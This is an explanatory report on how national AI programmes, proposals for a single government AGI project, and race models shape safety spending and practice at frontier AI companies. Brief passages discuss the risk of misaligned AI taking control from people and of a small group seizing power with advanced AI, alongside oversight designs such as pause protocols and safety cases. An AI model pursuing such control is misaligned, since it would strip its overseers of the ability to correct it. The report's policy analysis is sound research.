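# How a national AI programme affects safety practice and investment at private AI companies

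## What a national AI programme is and how it can change a private company

A national AI programme is an effort that a government leads or steers to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Some governments would run the laboratories themselves, while others work through private companies, using grants, contracts, rules and access to secret information. Private companies build the most capable general models, and no government has yet built one itself. The best known of these "frontier companies" in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For now, a national programme changes AI largely by changing what these companies do, including how much they put into safety.

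Safety spending means the money, computing power and staff time that a company uses to find and reduce the dangers of its models. It includes protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

### What the state does

National programmes differ most in how much the state does itself. At one extreme, the state builds the models, employs the researchers, owns the computers and holds the weights. The most ambitious version is a single government project, which would bring a country's frontier development into one organisation under state direction and leave a private company little to decide except whether to join.

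A state can instead give companies cash or computing power to build models to its specification, as South Korea does in its contest for a national foundation model (a general model on which others build products). A state that buys an existing model also gives the company public money, but the two sides then argue about terms of use, such as which tasks the company will let its model perform for an army.

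Ownership gives a government a share of the profits and perhaps a vote, but that vote may carry little power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects alongside its stockholders' returns. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A government that bought them all, for roughly $58 billion to $64 billion, could not outvote the founders on most matters, because a single share of another class, which the founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters. A trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board.

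Testing costs the government least. In pre-release testing, a government body or another outsider examines a model before the public can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) lists new institutions for assessing AI that existed by April 2025 in Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France, as well as the European Union's AI Office. Testing constrains a company more if the government can act on a bad result, for example by suspending the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model called Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its public release.

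Real programmes mix these forms. Soft nationalisation is growing state control through contracts, rules, access and ownership stakes, without a full takeover. One argument for expecting this rather than outright seizure is that a government mostly wants control of particular things, such as cyber capabilities and what reaches rival countries, and can get it without buying some of the world's largest corporations. The opposing argument is that a government frightened enough of what the next models could do would find the legal and financial obstacles to seizure smaller than they now appear. Both arguments could be right, but at different times.

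### Four channels

Whatever its form, a programme can reach a company's safety work by four routes: incentives, hiring, information and money.

A company's incentives depend mainly on whom it is racing and who punishes it for carelessness. A developer that slows down to test a model may hand the lead to one that does not, and industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Consistent with that view, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support in 2026 for the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such call depends on several well-resourced companies, in several countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. A state could help coordinate this, but it could also increase the pressure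 to hurry by entering the race itself or alarming a foreign government into doing so.

The economist Gan (2026) models this pressure in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* as a limit on delay. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe but cannot delay any level of capability by more than a fixed time, 12 months in the main scenario, because a rival could overtake the company at any point. A national programme could loosen that limit by bringing the rivals under one agreement, or tighten it by creating a new rival.

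Courts, customers, regulators and, in principle, shareholders now punish AI companies for carelessness. The state's incentives change when it also becomes a customer or an owner. A government that depends on a company's model has a reason to overlook the company's lapses, and a government that wants fewer restrictions on use can end up punishing the company for caution.

A national programme can affect companies through hiring, because few people can do safety research. When a government recruits safety researchers, companies may end up with fewer of them even if their safety budgets stay the same. For example, if a company's safety payroll covers 100 researchers and competition from a public project raises salaries by a quarter, the same payroll covers only 80. Companies can also benefit if a public institute trains people who later join them, or if secondments spread good practice between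 the institute and companies.

The state starts out knowing less than AI companies do about their systems. Stix and colleagues studied internal deployment, the use of a model solely inside the company that made it, and found a significant gap in what outsiders know about it. The most advanced systems are used inside the company first, where they may already be speeding up its research. The report suggests a possible exchange in which companies would be open with government about these systems and get access to energy and better security in return. Under such a programme, the state learns more. The public and rival companies may well learn less, because secret programmes often rely on compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the secret information their task requires and can keep safety findings from being shared.

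Money is the most visible channel, and it can work in either direction. Economists call it crowding out when private spending or effort falls because the state supplies the same thing or bids up its price. For example, a company might spend $100 million a year on safety, including $30 million on testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a public institute then spent $30 million running the same tests, the company might cut its own testing to $10 million. The company's safety spending would fall to $80 million, and the $30 million of public money would have added only $10 million of safety work.

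Crowding in is a rise in private spending or effort caused by public spending. Suppose the government spends its $30 million on a secure facility where the company can run tests that need classified knowledge. The tests reveal faults, and the company hires $15 million worth of extra staff to fix them. The company's own spending rises from $100 million to $115 million, and the total rises to $145 million. The effect of public spending therefore depends largely on whether the government duplicates the company's existing work or supplies something that makes that work more worthwhile. If the company in the earlier example had moved its spare $20 million to another safety problem, its safety spending would not have fallen.

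### What frontier companies already do

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of company practice in 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development and its reviewers mark against an absolute standard, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades. The grades are also based largely on public documents, so a company can score badly because it is secretive or because it neglects safety.

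Companies set their safety policy mainly through a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one, and all published or updated fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none. The frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

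Outside testing has become more common. OpenAI is strongest in this area, and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold, and some of them cite what competitors might do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the same pattern in the company's filing to sell shares. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

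The companies wrote these rules for conditions that are now arising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its 2 November filing that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its framework defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a further amendment that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

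Companies' security is harder to compare. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers protecting model weights from theft; the nearest are bug bounties for system vulnerabilities and a company's monitoring and control of its own models. Well-protected companies also have good reason to keep the details secret. This difficulty is a problem because security is one of the things a state is best placed to offer.

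### Staff, computing power and money

No comparable count of safety staff exists for the frontier companies. The institute surveyed all nine about their safety practices and teams, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Even complete answers would be hard to compare, because an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another.

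Computing power, or compute, is a little better documented. Gan finds in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. That share includes both safety research and the training of new models. In one scenario, he assumes that 5 per cent of compute goes to safety, 50 per cent to capability research and 45 per cent to customers, but nobody has measured these shares. Anthropic's share-sale documents, which Gan quotes, treat all the company's compute as interchangeable and list four uses for it: customers, internal work, research and building new models. They do not list safety separately.

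Pledges and proposals are well above 5 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, not a share of future compute, so if its total compute grew tenfold, the entire pledge would equal 2 per cent of the new total.

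Company accounts give exact figures for nearly everything except safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while the company returned to an operating loss. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Safety would have taken about $940 million of that at the 5 per cent Gan assumes, or less than $190 million at 1 per cent, and outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two.

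Disclosure has been getting worse in general. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that public offers of chips, electricity or secure buildings might influence a rich company where cash would not. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, and Rijo reports $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. A safety grant of $30 million would make little difference to such a company. But Anthropic also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available, and in the third quarter it paid $5 billion for capacity at short notice, at prices well above those of its long contracts. Cash could matter more to smaller companies and to those in countries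 with less private capital.

### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a programme is the difference between what a company does under it and what the same company would have done without it. Nobody observes the second, and comparing the company before and after the programme is a bad substitute in an industry growing this fast. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, having more than quadrupled in a year. If the company had spent a constant share of this on safety, its spending on safety compute would have grown just as fast, and someone comparing before and after could have credited the increase to any government programme that started in the meantime.

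Companies also take up safety measures for reasons of their own. On 29 September 2026 the White House signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments. Almost two weeks earlier, OpenAI's policy chief had said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies have also been planning a standards body without government oversight, as The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Some of what follows the accord would probably have happened without it. The big companies were also already weakening their pause pledges by the middle of 2026, so a programme that began that autumn did not cause that retreat.

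The usual method of comparing companies inside a programme with similar ones outside it works poorly for frontier companies, because there are very few of them and they react to one another. A programme that favours one company therefore also affects its rivals. If the favoured company speeds up and its rivals cut their testing to keep pace, the favoured company will look careful by comparison. Dated internal documents, such as a budget or hiring plan that predates the programme, are better evidence than a comparison of totals before and after it, but they are rarely public.

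Total research spending can rise while safety research falls, so it can be a misleading measure of a programme's effect on safety, even though companies report it and economists have estimated how public research money affects it. Gan's division of compute has 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If a programme rewards faster progress and the company moves to 60, 4 and 36, total research rises from 55 units to 64, which an economist would record as crowding in, while safety research falls by a fifth.

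Safety research is difficult to tell from capability research, even with access to the company's computers. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or runs one, but that distinguishing the two kinds of research is harder. Legitimate safety work can also make models more capable. A government that pays companies for each dollar they spend on safety research therefore gives them a reason to apply that label to work they already planned to do.

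## The proposal for a single government project

The idea of merging America's frontier AI companies under state direction reached a wide audience in 2024 through a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner wanted governments and investors to recognise how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake if the United States fell behind.

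Aschenbrenner thinks outright nationalisation is possible but expects a smoother process, in which the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. The legal arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government. After the most dangerous period, the companies would return to developing civilian products privately. He presents this mainly as a prediction, and events have not yet refuted it, since he expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre only around 2026 or 2027.

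In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan group that advises Congress, took up the idea in its annual report. The top one of its 32 recommendations, as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy, so a programme based on its proposal could pay the companies and leave them separate. Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China partly so that the project can use some of that lead to make the systems safe, whereas the commission's headline aim was to reach AGI first.

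Others have argued for a single project on security grounds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls all the American frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party have infiltrated them. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, but it persuades people who would otherwise leave the companies alone.

In 2026 the US government intervened in narrower ways than a merger, such as by ordering the suspension of Fable 5. The leading companies' conditional support for a pause that year gives the proposal some indirect backing, since a merger would ensure that their American competitors paused too. But their plan for a standards body without government oversight suggests they would much rather coordinate among themselves.

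### Whether a merger would free companies to be careful

A developer that finds something worrying in a model needs time to investigate, and how long it can pause without losing its lead depends on how far behind its nearest rival is. Suppose the leading American company will reach some dangerous level of capability in month 24, a second American company in month 25 and the best Chinese developer in month 30. The leader can pause for one month before the second company catches up. If the two American companies merge, they can pause for six months. If pooling their chips also brings the date forward to month 20, they can pause for ten. These figures assume that no rival steals the model's weights, which would eliminate the lead.

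The numbers are invented, but this is roughly how the argument for a merger works. The most detailed reply is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by the research group Forethought, which describes it as a rough note and updated it in March 2025. The note accepts parts of the argument but disputes how strong a case they make for a merger.

**Domestic rivals.** Aschenbrenner fears that competition could push every company to rush through the period when AI begins to speed up AI research, and that at least some would neglect safety. He doubts that regulation could keep up with a situation that changes every week. Four companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, which gives his argument some support. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards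 if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping, and no other American developer would gain by ignoring it.

Forethought's researchers agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and a regulator could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. In a merged project, a fault that a competitor would have wanted to expose is known only to colleagues of the people responsible for it, and they may all have signed the same secrecy agreements.

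The companies' conduct up to 2026 fits both accounts, since outside testing became more common while their pledges to pause became weaker. Companies may compete on precautions that take little time, such as letting an outsider test a model, and give up those that could lose them the lead. If so, a merger would help most with long delays and do most harm to quicker forms of openness, such as outside testing.

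**The lead over China.** A merger would extend the American lead by less if China responded by centralising its own developers, which Forethought expects it might do. In the example above, suppose this moves the Chinese date from month 30 to month 24. The merged American project, ready in month 20, could then stop for four months. That is better than the one month the leader had when it was racing a domestic rival, but worse than the six months both American companies would have had if a regulator had made them stop together. The case for a merger therefore depends heavily on what the government could achieve without one.

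The speed-up from pooling chips is uncertain too. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

The political difficulty is at least as serious. A government that has raised large sums to beat China will find it hard to announce a halt, even with a large lead.

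Governments can also misjudge their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. She proposes separating the officials who track China from the people building the system, because the builders have a motive to exaggerate the threat.

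**Security.** Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies the project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the threats companies faced using a five-level security scale published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. No AI company reached level three in 2024. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but stopping a determined state takes level four or five.

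Those levels are unpleasant to work under. Staff may have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects severe effects on recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Some of the measures might be illegal for a company acting alone, because American employers are not allowed to turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it. He therefore thinks companies are unlikely to adopt these measures unless the government requires and helps all of them to do so.

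This is a good argument for state involvement in security, but a weaker one for a merger. Forethought thinks the government could, in principle, supply or require strong security at several companies. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more people and buildings to protect. The researchers conclude that a merger would probably protect the weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

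### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident centralising AI development would be good. Its best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power, though it calls this guess very uncertain. The project would have no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the government and the developer would become less independent of each other. In the extreme case, a small group could use the most advanced systems to seize control of the country.

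That verdict rests on an argument about political power, so someone interested only in safety practice cannot simply adopt it. On safety, the researchers claim only that centralising would not significantly reduce the risk of AI taking control from people. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept most of their reasoning and still favour a merger.

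They say they could be wrong if strong security is feasible only at a single project, if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, or if China lacks the chips to speed up. On regulation, the suspension of Fable 5 showed that the US government can stop one company's model without owning the company, but holding back several companies at once for months would be much harder.

Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than the number of projects. A well-run single project might only train and safety-test the base models, then share access with companies that adapt and sell them. A good version with several projects might leave companies independent but require a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable system.

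### What would happen to companies outside the project

A company that stayed out of the project would still need chips, researchers and permission to train large models, and the government could restrict any of these.

The project could effectively ban frontier training elsewhere by taking most of the available AI chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and control the distribution of materials essential to that work. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act would support taking the chips without Congress or the courts. A more direct method would be to make frontier development illegal without a licence and give a licence to only one organisation. Bostrom (2025) describes this option in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* but does not recommend it.

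Staff would be harder to control. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the project might draft in many or even most of the AI companies' employees. She would therefore look for independent overseers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. But METR also tests models for private companies, so if its staff went to oversee the government project, the companies left outside could lose some of their best external examiners as well as their own researchers.

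Safety spending at those companies would probably fall, but that might do little harm, because a company that can no longer train frontier models has less reason to test for dangers that only those models pose. The worry is a company that loses its safety staff to the project but keeps enough computing power to build something dangerous.

### Safety rules for the companies inside

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project safer, and takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable. She draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but does not say how many interviews she held, so her proposals are best read as an informed design rather than a measure of expert agreement. She announces four priorities but sets out only three: continuing to assess how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keeping the ability to abandon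 the race, and planning from the start for what happens after AGI.

Her seven safety features are information escalation, pause protocols, board oversight, audit and risk monitoring, a division for intelligence and geopolitical planning, a project to verify international agreements, and a plan for automated research. Several would change the daily work of company staff who serve as contractors.

Under the pause protocols, any technical employee could halt a training run through a designated contact, and longer halts would need more senior approval. Developers would also have to make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) before training, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve each step by a supermajority.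 These rules are stricter than the companies' own frameworks, which Hastings-Woodhouse criticises for vague thresholds, and companies could not relax them if a competitor was catching up.

Under information escalation, teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Contractors could use a formal channel to dispute safety decisions. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but a danger from AI may be hard to specify in advance. She suggests protecting anyone who speaks up in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

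The verification project would involve the chip designer Nvidia as well as the AI developers. Nvidia would develop chips that help enforce limits on AI training, under a defence contract that the government could force it to prioritise. The plan for automated research would cap how much AI could speed up the project's work. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A company has little incentive to accept such a cap while its competitors have none.

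Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than those of 2025. That delay would conflict with the purpose of a programme founded to race to AGI. A government could fairly easily adopt either the commission's goal or her rules, but to adopt both it would need to tell Congress that the project might have to stop.

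### How likely a takeover is

Buying the leading AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and Belfield expects fierce legal and political opposition to taking them for less. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, so paying below market price would also mean losses for the people the government most needed. The largest technology companies have built their AI work into the rest of their business, so it would be difficult to remove an AI laboratory without disrupting the rest.

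Soft nationalisation avoids most of these problems because the government can start by vetting staff, restricting customers or limiting training, and add controls as its concern grows. Even a government frightened enough to seize the companies would probably try several of these measures first, and whether it went further would depend partly on how well they worked.

Rising costs need not force a merger either. Forethought notes that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. If each spent $100 billion on training and total revenue were $250 billion, each would take in $125 billion. Domestic competition could therefore keep putting pressure on safety even under a great deal of state control.

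The most systematic estimates come from a three-hour online workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Eleven of the 26 people invited took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose backgrounds included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which participants make private estimates, see and discuss one another's reasoning, and then revise their numbers without having to agree.

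The participants had to assume that an American developer would build the first AI that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, and would do so by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it saw fit. The average answer was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent. Policy experts said 40 per cent and forecasters 28. Participants also divided their estimated probability among five forms of project.

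| Form of project | Estimate | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government avoids picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company gets funding and perhaps legal protection | Congress may be slow to pay |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The state could hire staff after banning private work | Government laboratories are far behind |
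| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it | Employees might resign |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A rival's breakthrough could demand speed | Companies are already trying to build it |

Aschenbrenner's merger is closest to the consortium, at 14 per cent. The consortium and the willing contractor together make up 23 of the 34 points, so participants thought that if the government led, it would probably do so with the companies' cooperation. They reasoned that a safety-minded company might volunteer to influence the project's speed and precautions, and that companies might also volunteer because they feared coercion later.

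The organisers showed participants 35 past American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of the notable AI developments. Weighting the five groups equally gave a government-led share of 59 per cent, well above the participants' final estimate. Most participants raised their estimates a little after seeing these data, but their final estimates stayed close to their first ones. The workshop is therefore a useful record of informed opinion, but weaker evidence that discussion made the estimates more accurate.

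Four participants thought that the system might be built before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Their point has become more pressing since Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The estimate also leaves out the case where a company builds the system and the government then acquires it, which three participants thought more likely.

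### Alternatives that let companies keep their profits

Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares, and the host government regulates the work. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. Managers, staff and investors would have more reason to cooperate than under a state takeover, and foreign shareholders would have slightly less reason to support a rival project.

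Bostrom's model does not by itself make companies more careful. If several companies compete, one that withholds a harmful product may leave the profit to another. He acknowledges this and takes no side on whether there should be one company or many. Some of his protections against seizure could weaken security. Spreading data centres across several countries makes them harder for the United States to confiscate but creates more sites to guard. He recommends it only as far as security allows.

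Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, allied governments and the companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Companies would join because they could profit from the results and because the partnership would get the newest chips first. Later, it might have exclusive access to those chips for a time. Companies outside the partnership could then build smaller models or adapt the partnership's, and buy the older chips once the partnership had moved to newer ones.

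In his own judgement, this partnership would be safer than either private companies or a purely national project, but less feasible than both. He expects that a clear lead over China would give the partnership time for testing, and that the need to keep allies and companies on board would discourage reckless decisions. But the partnership would absorb the remaining private projects only after a pilot and at least one larger round of investment. He expects a decision on a new round every one to two years, so companies could spend several years helping to build the partnership while still racing one another outside it.

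## Models of a race in which the state takes part

The argument about how long a leading developer can pause without losing its lead also has a mathematical form. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that many later ones build on. Most of these models leave out government, so to see what a national programme might do, a reader has to change the inputs as the programme would, for example by adding a team, merging two teams or lowering the price of computing power.

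### How a lead pays for safety

In the original model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

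A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader chooses a safety level s. The second team can overtake only with a safety level below s minus the leader's lead in capability, so overtaking is worth at most s − lead. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity). The second team will overtake if

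s − lead > s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s > lead ÷ enmity.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If the leader tried 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.35 if it let the leader win. If a government gives the leader chips or staff that increase its lead to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster halves from 40 to 20 per cent.

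If the government instead starts its own laboratory, which comes within 0.1 of the leader, and enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.1. Most of the drop comes from how close the new laboratory is, since safety would fall to 0.2 even if enmity stayed at 0.5. A state laboratory that is far behind can also reduce safety if its arrival alarms everyone enough to raise enmity to 1. The leader then keeps its original lead of 0.3, but safety falls to 0.3.

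A merger helps by removing the nearest rival. If the first two teams merge and the next is 0.5 behind, the merged team can maintain complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging mergers is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that teams can face a higher risk of disaster when they know more about each other's capabilities. In one case, two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. A government that measured and published who was ahead could therefore make this race more dangerous.

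The model leaves out much that a national programme would change. Teams choose their precautions once and cannot buy more safety. Only the winner can cause a disaster, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and there are no customers or courts. A state laboratory in this model must have the same goals as the other teams, so it cannot enter the race to slow it down.

### What cheaper computing power does

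Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly results improve as it adds computing power. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Safety is expressed as odds, so a safety of 3 means odds of three to one against disaster, or a 75 per cent chance of avoiding it.

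The remaining number, θ, is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off, which is generally the capability or speed that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Here it is the extra safety work that a more capable system needs. For example, a self-driving car that works only on motorways is easier to make safe than one that also handles city streets, so θ is positive. The trade-off could be small or even negative where customers refuse to buy anything unsafe, as they might with such cars.

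Whether cheap computing power makes developers safer depends on θ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy lets every developer use four times as much computing power for each purpose. Performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would also double safety, but higher performance makes the system harder to secure. If θ is 0.5, the odds against disaster rise from 3 to about 4.2, and the chance of avoiding it rises from 75 to 81 per cent. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 1.5 and the chance to 60 per cent.

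For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β, which is 1 in this example. A government that offers cheap chips to all its AI companies is therefore betting that the trade-off is mild. The evidence for this is thin. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew, but those models were far less capable than the ones governments now worry about.

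If a government subsidises only one company, and the subsidy is large enough, the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A company that also valued better performance for its own sake, or a government that wanted the system sooner, would spend some of the advantage on speed.

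Smaller subsidies can have the opposite effect. As one developer's price falls, safety at first gets worse unless the trade-off is weak, and improves only once the discount is very large. In several of the examples, the favoured developer pays half its rival's price, and even that discount is too small to push the rival out of the race. In one of these examples, the best policy when the trade-off is steep is to subsidise nobody.

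Jensen and colleagues usually describe a developer as careful if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising the more careful of two developers often reduces safety if their beliefs differ only somewhat. Subsidising the careful developer is the better choice if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

The careful developer spends part of the subsidy on performance, which can make its own system harder to secure. It was also less likely to cut corners under pressure, so relieving the pressure on it achieves less than relieving the pressure on its rival. To take invented figures, suppose the careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 80 per cent, and either can cause one. The chance that both avoid it is 72 per cent. If a subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 92 per cent, but the rival, now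 further behind, cuts its precautions and its chance drops to 75 per cent, the combined chance falls to 69 per cent. A subsidy could therefore make the company that receives it safer and still increase the total danger.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that developers take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The players were not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

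Jensen and colleagues solved their model for many sets of numbers, so they describe their results as robust observations, not proofs. They suggest that future research study subsidies that require the recipient to commit to a level of safety. A government making grants could already try this, but it would need a way to check whether the recipient kept the commitment.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

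Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the reasons competing laboratories go faster than they would under a shared rule. He models three laboratories from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. He again assumes that 5 per cent of computing power goes to safety, and each laboratory chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Slower research allows more time for safety knowledge to build up but also means more months of exposure to dangerous systems.

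A laboratory will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risks added up. Under a common rule that treats the laboratories as one, the hurdle is 0.0025, because the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later. For competing laboratories it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

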